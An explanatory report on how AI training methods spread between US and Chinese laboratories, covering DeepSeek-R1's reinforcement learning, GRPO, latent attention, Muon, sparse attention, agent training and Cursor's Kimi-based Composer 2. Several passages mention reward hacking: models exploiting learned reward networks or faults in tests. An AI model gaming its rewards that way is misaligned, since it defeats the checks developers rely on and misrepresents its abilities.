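DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, to see whether a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating worked examples (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

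The scores, which researchers call verifiable rewards, came from automatic checks of the answers. For mathematics problems, a program gave the model 1 if its final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in separately marked sections. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

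They also decided against using a second neural network to score the reasoning. Such a network makes mistakes, and during long RL runs the model being trained tends to find answers that the network overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. A fixed rule that checks the final answer is much harder to exploit.

None of these rewards specified how to solve a problem, but over 10,400 training steps R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought became much longer. Words associated with checking and revising, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as common. The model had started to go back over its work because answers produced that way were more often correct.

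### Group relative policy optimisation

The rewards say which answers were good, but the developer also needs a rule for turning them into changes to the weights. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. One round works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question.
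2. A program gives each answer a reward, *r*₁ to *r*_G.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write answers with positive advantages and less likely to write those with negative ones.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

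The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

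A correct answer to a hard question therefore counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. If six of the eight answers had been correct, each correct answer would have received only +0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no information about which answers to favour. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve sometimes but not always, so the base model must already be fairly capable.

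To keep each update from going too far, GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model would write answer *i*, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for a good answer increases the total, but the clip removes any further benefit once $\rho_i$ passes $1+\varepsilon$. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek used a small penalty and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move a long way from where it began.

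GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. PPO trains an additional "value model", often as large as the main one, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model takes up a lot of memory, and its prediction is particularly difficult when the main model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. But when Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems with a small model, PPO did nearly as well once they had tuned one of its settings. GRPO reduced the computing resources needed for training, but a laboratory could probably have trained a reasoning model without it.

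### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at solving problems but unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Fine-tuning on a small set of examples.** The researchers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, then used human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite them in a clearer style. They fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
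2. **RL on reasoning problems.** This stage used the same kind of checkable rewards as R1-Zero, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. **Fine-tuning on a large set of examples.** The model from stage 2 wrote many answers, and the researchers kept the correct ones. They combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again.
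4. **RL on all kinds of tasks.** The researchers kept the checkable rewards for reasoning and added neural networks that scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to include R1, similarly argues that DeepSeek could introduce these less reliable rewards only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

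| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard (quality of general answers) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

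R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 at mathematics and better at science, where it equalled o1. The later stages mostly improved programming and made the model more useful for ordinary requests.

DeepSeek's main training runs on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, less than 12 days in total. The often-quoted cost of $294,000 covers these runs and the preparation of the fine-tuning data, but not the base model, the preliminary experiments or the researchers' salaries.

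### How much the new method was worth

Epoch AI estimated the size of the advance by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to equal o1. The researchers fitted a curve *f* that relates the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their benchmark scores. If *s* is the reasoning model's score and *C*₀ is the compute of the ordinary model it came from, the compute-equivalent gain is

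$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C_0}$$

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining compute to get the same improvement without reasoning. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. Epoch AI considers this gain plausibly larger than the one from the transformer or from mixture-of-experts designs, at least on the benchmarks it studied.

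The estimate is uncertain because it rests on few models and assumes that o1 came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Part of the gain comes from letting the model write more before answering, which makes every answer more expensive. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and a creative writing test showed little. The researchers could not make a similar estimate for DeepSeek because it had too few models to fit a curve.

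Epoch AI later estimated R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, calling the o1 figure a speculative guess. DeepSeek seems to have come close to o1 with about a tenth of the compute, but most of that difference lies in the base models. Pretraining V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), which is most of R1's total. The comparison shows that DeepSeek had an efficient base model, but it provides little evidence about whether its reasoning training was more efficient than OpenAI's.

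### Why the method spread so quickly

One explanation is that the method was simple once a laboratory knew it worked. R1-Zero needed a strong base model, problems with known answers and an existing RL algorithm. OpenAI's announcement had pointed to RL on chains of thought and shown that more of it kept helping, so rivals knew where to put their effort. Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5 supports this explanation. Moonshot also rewarded correct final answers and did without a value model, and it reached nearly the same AIME score as DeepSeek in the same month.

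The method was less obvious beforehand. Guo and colleagues describe two more complicated approaches that they tried without success. One was to score each step of the reasoning, as OpenAI researchers had proposed in 2023. It was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the scoring model encouraged reward hacking. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and had worked for board games. Language has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search often got stuck. A fuller announcement from OpenAI might have saved DeepSeek this work, so OpenAI's secrecy probably did delay its rivals somewhat.

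Earlier public research had supplied nearly all the components. Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. STaR, published the same year, described a method for fine-tuning a model on those of its own chains of thought that led to correct answers. PPO dated from 2017. This work made fast copying possible, but it had been public for years, so it cannot explain why several reasoning models appeared within four months of o1.

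The quality of base models explains some of the timing. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers grew longer and repetitive without meaningfully improving on AIME. RL began to work well on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues think V3-Base's training on a large amount of mathematics and code also helped, because the model could already produce some correct solutions for RL to reinforce. Few laboratories had an equally good base model much before 2024.

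DeepSeek may also have been working towards the same result before OpenAI's announcement. It had already published GRPO and used rule-based rewards for mathematics, and 69 days is a short time to develop and train a new kind of model from scratch. It also had a suitable base model in DeepSeek-V2.5, which its release list (2024) dates to 5 September, a week before o1-preview. Epoch AI mentions an early version of R1 built on V2.5. But DeepSeek had not shown a reasoning model like o1 before September. The R1 paper mentions RL experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, but does not make clear whether DeepSeek ran them before o1 appeared or ran them later on an older model. Parallel work probably shortened the lag, though no public record shows how far DeepSeek had got.

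The remaining explanation is that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs. This was possible in principle. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported good results in mathematics from distilling o1's answers into another model. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says that it did not add them deliberately and that the data ended in July 2024, before o1 was released. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought, the part of its output that a developer would most want to copy.

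The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment is better evidence, because the model dates from August 2024, before o1's release, and cannot have been trained on o1's reasoning. After RL it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. The score is low, but the gain shows that RL can greatly improve reasoning without help from o1. Outsiders cannot verify everything DeepSeek put into R1, and text from older OpenAI models may have improved its base model. Still, copying o1's outputs was not necessary, and it is a poor explanation for R1-Zero in particular.

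Rivals may not have tried very hard to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method before September 2024. News reports about the secret project, first called Q* and later Strawberry, had circulated since November 2023, but a laboratory could not tell whether the rumoured method was worth a large share of its compute and its best researchers. After the announcement, it could see the scores and try the model itself. This could explain why rivals did not reproduce the method from the rumours, even if it was easy. Some observers cite that failure as a reason to doubt that a few hints in the announcement could have made such a difference.

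The behaviour of OpenAI's US rivals fits this reply. Google released its first reasoning model in December 2024, a month after DeepSeek's preview, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. These companies were no quicker to release a model than DeepSeek, although they were nearby and their staff could hear more of the gossip about OpenAI. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, an experienced laboratory needed very little time to reproduce the method once it decided to, and most of the wait for a public model went into scaling up the training and preparing a product.

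Rivals therefore probably moved fast because o1 showed that the approach was valuable and they already had its components. DeepSeek's earlier work on RL helps explain why it was the first of them.

### Why other techniques may take longer

Unlike a new pretraining method, reasoning training worked on base models that DeepSeek already had or was about to finish, in runs lasting days. It also suited tasks that a computer can check in seconds. Software engineering tasks take longer to check, so DeepSeek did little RL on them. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, seven points above DeepSeek-V3, while its AIME score was twice V3's. A lab copying a technique has more to build before training can start if the technique depends on slow tests, realistic software environments or expert judgement.

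The size of the gain also mattered. Few innovations improve a model as much as nine times the pretraining compute would, and a laboratory has less reason to drop its other projects for a small improvement, which it may not even notice. OpenAI had to describe o1 as a new kind of model to sell it, but a company can add a more efficient training method to its next product without telling anyone.

The 130 days also run from a public date, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time earlier.

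Epoch AI's other example of fast copying is a less complete replication. In late 2020 DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but disclosed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a common measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team knew from DeepMind that the problem was solvable and roughly what design to use, but it did not recover all the details that made AlphaFold 2 so accurate.

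## 2025: Chinese laboratories publish methods that others adopt

DeepSeek published R1's method along with its weights, and during 2025 Moonshot and Zhipu also released detailed reports on their largest models. These reports were public, so Chinese companies learned from one another and US companies could learn from the reports too. Latent attention, the Muon optimiser and sparse attention are the easiest methods to trace, because developers who adopted them usually named their source.

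### Latent attention and the key-value cache

A transformer generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Every layer contains many attention "heads" that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value goes into the output.

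The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token of a conversation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that reading the cache from memory limits a model's writing speed more than the arithmetic does.

With *L* layers, *n* heads per layer, *d* numbers per head and *b* bytes per number, ordinary attention stores

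$$2 \times L \times n \times d \times b$$

bytes for each token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 61 layers, 128 heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would need 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 3,997,696 bytes, or about 4 MB per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would fill 512 GB, more than the memory of six H800 chips.

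DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values together. The layer multiplies the token's representation *h* by a matrix to get a much shorter list *c*, the latent vector, and later reconstructs the keys *k* and values *v* from it:

$$c = W_D h, \qquad k = W_K c, \qquad v = W_V c$$

Only *c* and a short extra key that records the token's position have to stay in memory. In V3 these have 512 and 64 numbers, so the cache takes 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, 57 times less than before. The model learns the three matrices during pretraining along with its other weights.

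| Model and type of attention | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary attention (hypothetical) | 3,998 KB | 512 GB |
| Llama-3.1 405B, grouped-query attention | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, grouped-query attention | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, latent attention | 70 KB | 9 GB |

The practical gain was smaller than the factor of 57, because DeepSeek's competitors no longer used ordinary attention. Meta and Alibaba used grouped-query attention, a Google method from 2023 in which several heads share the same keys and values. V3's cache was five to seven times smaller than those of their models.

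DeepSeek introduced latent attention with V2 in May 2024. Moonshot used it 14 months later in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model whose overall design closely follows DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. Having fewer heads reduces the computation for long texts but does not shrink the latent cache, whose size does not depend on the number of heads. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company Motif Technologies that also uses latent attention.

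Many developers read about DeepSeek-V2's multi-head latent attention but did not adopt it. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, both released more than a year after DeepSeek-V2, still used grouped-query attention. Grouped-query attention is simpler and already saves a lot of memory, which is probably why these developers saw no need to change.

### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns the results of each training step into changes to the model's weights. Most developers of large models used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon, which the US researcher Keller Jordan released in late 2024, works out the changes for each matrix of weights as a whole.

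The procedure starts from the gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the model's errors, and averages the recent ones into a matrix *M*. This matrix is the product of three others, *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon drops the strengths and changes the weights *W* by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{T}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose *M* has three directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1. An update in proportion to *M* would consist almost entirely of the first, while Muon gives all three the same strength. The weak directions can contain things that rarely come up in the training data but that the model still needs to learn. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates their product with a few matrix multiplications.

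Jordan had tested Muon mainly on models about the size of GPT-2. In February 2025, roughly four months after he released it, Moonshot published a version for larger models. Its researchers added weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing without limit, and rescaled the updates so that matrices of different shapes would change at similar rates. They reported that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW to reach the same result, and used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight.

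When Moonshot trained larger models, the attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, kept growing until they risked ruining the run. Moonshot's solution for Kimi K2, QK-Clip, checks the largest score *S* in each head. If *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, the training software multiplies the query weights and the key weights by √(*τ*/*S*). With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights and the score falls to 100. Moonshot reported that K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, which had caused more than 30 failed trials for the GLM-130B team three years earlier.

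Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 in the same month. DeepSeek had trained V3 with AdamW, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a switch to Muon for faster and more stable training. It cites both Jordan's work and Moonshot's. Motif adopted QK-Clip as well, with Moonshot's threshold of 100 for the main part of pretraining and 200 for a later stage on long texts.

Muon had also returned to the United States by then. Arcee AI, working with two other US companies, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, used it to train Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites Moonshot's warning that attention scores grow faster under Muon than under AdamW. To prevent this, the developers rescaled the queries and keys before multiplying them, citing Zhipu's finding that this had kept the scores in GLM-4.5 within a stable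 range. Arcee therefore drew on two Chinese companies' experience of using a US invention at a scale that Jordan had not tried.

Nvidia's documentation for its reinforcement learning software now includes a guide to Muon, which *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites. The paper also cautions that developers have to get the whole recipe right, including the update scaling, learning rate and regularisation. This need for detail also made Moonshot's reports valuable, since Jordan's original description did not include settings for a trillion-parameter model.

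### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes the cache smaller, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. A text ten times longer therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons.

The idea was already old. OpenAI researchers published a sparse transformer in 2019, and GPT-3 used a similar design in half its layers. Those models skipped tokens according to a fixed pattern, so they could miss a relevant sentence far back in the text. DeepSeek's version, which first appeared in the experimental model V3.2-Exp in September 2025, learns which tokens to keep:

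1. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score.
2. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The full attention calculation runs on those tokens only.

At the end of a 128,000-token text, the compute-intensive third step covers less than 2% of the tokens. The indexer still processes all of them, but it does very little computation on each. DeepSeek added the method to an existing model with some further training, without repeating the pretraining. Zhipu used it in GLM-5 in February 2026, less than five months after the release of V3.2-Exp.

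In V4, DeepSeek replaced V3's attention layers with two new kinds. One kind merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, then uses the indexer to select among the merged entries, while keeping a small window of recent tokens in full. The other merges far more tokens into each entry but attends to all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its cache, even though it has more active parameters. If V3.2's cache is as large per token as V3's, it takes up about 70 GB at that length and V4-Pro's takes up about 7 GB, whereas the cache for ordinary attention at V3's size would have taken up 4 TB.

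| Model | Date | Latent attention | Muon | DeepSeek's sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trinity Large (US) | Early 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Replaced | Yes | Yes |

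V4 also uses hyper-connections, which ByteDance invented. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running representation of the token. Hyper-connections keep several such representations and mix them between layers with a learned matrix. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many of these layers. It solved this by requiring that the matrix have no negative entries and that each row and column add up to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

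### Agent training

Training an agent requires more preparation than training a reasoning model. R1's mathematics training needed only questions with known answers, whereas agent training needs a working environment for every task, such as a copy of a software project in an isolated container. The developer has to run a great many of these environments at once. In each one, the model reads files, runs commands and responds to the results, sometimes over hundreds of steps. A program then scores the final state, perhaps by running tests, and the score is the reward for RL.

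US companies demonstrated the approach through products. In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and said it had used RL on tasks that required a browser and programming tools. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, the same month. In June, Moonshot announced Kimi-Researcher, a search agent trained with RL. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both trained for tool use and software work, followed in July.

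The technique lag for agents was four to six months, counting from the release of Deep Research, compared with 69 to 130 days for reasoning models. The need to build environments could explain the extra time, but these dates do not establish the cause. Moonshot and Zhipu also had to develop new base models, and Chinese companies may have begun work on agents before February.

The Chinese reports describe in some detail how the developers produced their training tasks. For K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. It then used language models to generate tasks, play the users and simulate the tools' responses, and another model to filter out the failed attempts. For programming tasks, it used real containers. Zhipu trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent work and conversation before combining them, and it published the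 software it used for RL.

DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2, and used more than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. A year earlier, V3's post-training used 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU hours, or less than 0.2%, though that excludes the work on R1, from which V3 also benefited. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models for agent tasks and other subjects, each with supervised examples and then GRPO, and trained a single model to imitate them all.

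None of the three companies released its full collection of tasks, environments and successful attempts. A rival can learn from the reports how to organise agent training, but it must still find suitable software projects, write reliable tests and stop the model from exploiting faults in those tests. The unreleased materials may be worth more than the algorithm, since GRPO and its variants are public.

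Cursor has an advantage in this work because it owns the code editor in which its agent operates. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes RL in the same software environment that customers use, on tasks that resemble their requests. Cursor added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for mistakes such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. It also removed the step in GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation, because that step exaggerates trivial differences when every attempt in the group is equally correct. Like the Chinese companies, Cursor explained its methods in detail and kept its training data private.

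### A US product on a Chinese model

Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2 after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, prediction of Cursor's own code, ability to track a program's state, and efficiency. To test whether its extra pretraining on code was worthwhile, Cursor trained three copies of a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for different lengths of time and then gave each the same RL run. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards in RL.

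Cursor's March 2026 announcement of Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer noticed the name in an identifier that Cursor's servers returned. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts open models. Cursor's later research post, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

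A Cursor vice president told users that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor puts its own share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights. If both figures count compute the same way, Cursor's training used about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2 and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

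Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and cost $0.50 per million input tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor achieved this without paying for a trillion-parameter pretraining run, which would probably have been the largest obstacle for a company of its kind. Cursor may not depend on Moonshot for long, however, because it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute.

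### Who uses Chinese open models

Two studies from 2026 measured use more widely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Dunivin trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model in their research from papers that only mentioned one, and to exclude statements about help with writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In tests, the classifier for actual use was right about 89% of the time.

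Dunivin separated papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from those that used several. Researchers who use one family have usually picked it as a tool for a task, while those who use several are often comparing models. The table gives the share of 2026 papers that used each family.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (US, mostly closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
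| Qwen (China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (US, open) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral (France, mostly open) | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Among papers that used a single model family, GPT's share was 80.9% in 2023. In 2026, open-weight models accounted for 44% of these papers, and Chinese models made up about three-fifths of that open-weight use. Llama's share had fallen from 12.0% the year before.

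Much of this growth took place in China. After adjusting for publication date and research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a lead or final author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. Use in the second group also grew quickly, from 0.3% in 2023. Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to choose non-Chinese open models, which suggests that a general preference for open models does not explain the gap.

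The national comparison is missing much of its data, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. The overall shares do not have this problem, but they cover published research, which lags behind current practice by months and may differ from what companies do.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, combined records from the code-sharing site GitHub with research papers and US patents. They found that US and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The apparent conflict with Dunivin's findings may reflect what each study counted. Jin and colleagues looked for five model families in titles and abstracts, where a paper may name a model only to compare it with others. Dunivin's national comparison examined the full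 text of papers that relied on one family. US researchers could therefore test Qwen about as often as Chinese researchers do while relying on it much less.

Jin and colleagues also examined papers by staff at 35 US and 11 Chinese company groups. Both mentioned models from both countries, with a modest preference for their own. Patents, however, frequently mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. The researchers suggest that legal review and political caution keep companies from naming Chinese models. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing and Chinese models became popular only recently.

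Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub (copies of a software project that developers make in their own accounts) around four US policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. Three were export controls and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, which subsidised US chip production. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the US group. They read this as a sign that restrictions made open models more attractive in China.

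This is weak evidence for such an effect. The analysis assigned each fork to China or the United States by the time of day, so it also counted developers in Europe and India as Chinese or American. Other events, such as DeepSeek's release of V3, may also have contributed. V3 came out less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, within the five weeks that the analysis covers.

### Whether the exchange favours either side

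Chinese laboratories have followed in the main changes in what AI products can do, since US companies were the first to release chatbots, reasoning models and agents to the public. Chinese models also remain behind in measured ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek estimated V4 trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning, and that a US government testing centre put V4's overall lag at about eight months.

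The claim is wrong about methods. Besides Muon, the Trinity team used Alibaba's gated attention, part of DeepSeek's method for splitting text into tokens, and DeepSeek's way of keeping a mixture-of-experts model balanced. DeepSeek's balancing method adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. It lowers the bias by a fixed amount if the expert has received too many tokens and raises it if the expert has received too few. When Trinity Large's router became unstable, Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the fixed steps kept the bias from ever settling on the right value. They made the steps shrink as the load approached its target and published the change.

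DeepSeek's inventions also build on US research, and few of the methods in these models come from only one country. DeepSeek based its multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict tokens beyond the next one, on work by researchers at Meta. Cursor later added the technique to Composer 2.

It is much less clear how far Chinese methods have helped the US companies at the frontier. The documented adopters are smaller developers that publish their designs or start from open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use latent attention or Muon without disclosing it, or may have found something better. OpenAI used grouped-query attention in gpt-oss, which suggests that it did not simply adopt DeepSeek's design, although its closed models may differ.

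Even if methods move in both directions, one side may benefit more. US companies can read a Chinese report the day it is published, while Chinese companies often have to work out a US method from a product. Suppose, for illustration, that secret US methods improve training efficiency by 60% a year and take eight months to reach China, while published Chinese methods improve it by 20% a year and take US companies four months to adopt. Chinese developers would then be missing eight months of US progress, a factor of about 1.37, and US developers would be missing four months of Chinese progress, a factor of about 1.06. US developers would have an efficiency advantage of about 29%, in addition to their larger supply of chips.

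A method can also help some companies more than others. A smaller cache especially helps a company that cannot buy enough chips, so DeepSeek has a stronger reason than Google to look for one. But a developer with more chips can use the same saving to serve more customers or run longer training, as Pilz, Heim and Brown's analysis of efficiency gains implies. Publishing also brings Chinese companies outside improvements, such as Arcee's, and commercial partners, such as Cursor. These benefits may justify openness for a company that is behind, even when its US rivals learn more from its reports than it learns from theirs.

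## 2024 to 2026: trade secrets, staff moves and theft

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish little about how they train their leading models. How well this secrecy protects a US lead depends on how much the withheld knowledge would help Chinese developers and how soon they would get it anyway, through former employees, theft or their own experiments.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a leak

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He predicted that US laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of employees had access to important secrets, that the laboratories did almost nothing to check their backgrounds or limit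 what they could see, and that researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco.

Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and that US laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their methods to themselves. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, use a similar rate. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are *τ* months ahead of a rival's needs less compute by a factor of

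$$G = 2^{\tau/8}$$

A two-year lead in methods gives a factor of 8, and a factor of 100 would take almost four and a half years. A seven-month lead gives a factor of 1.8, and the 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 give about 1.4. Aschenbrenner's high valuation therefore holds only if the secrets are kept for years.

His forecast period ended in June 2026. He was right that the next big advance would involve reinforcement learning, but a Chinese company had the method sooner than he predicted: DeepSeek released R1 seven months after his essays. DeepSeek's earlier work on reinforcement learning and OpenAI's announcement of o1 are enough to explain R1 without a leak. R1's quick release also counts against his assumption that secrecy alone would keep US laboratories years ahead.

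Outsiders cannot tell whether other secrets leaked, because a successful spy has no reason to reveal the theft and the length of the lag is not conclusive. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all the US laboratories' research every night, but the quotation includes no evidence.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

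A model's weights are a very large file, which a company can keep on a few secured servers and off laptops. The RAND study explains that algorithmic insights are harder to contain because they are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' memories, and many employees need them for their daily work. Outsiders can also infer some of them from the product, as happened with reasoning models.

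Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code would be hard to steal, but someone could learn the basic idea of the transformer's attention mechanism from a casual conversation. A company therefore cannot protect itself by securing only a few large files.

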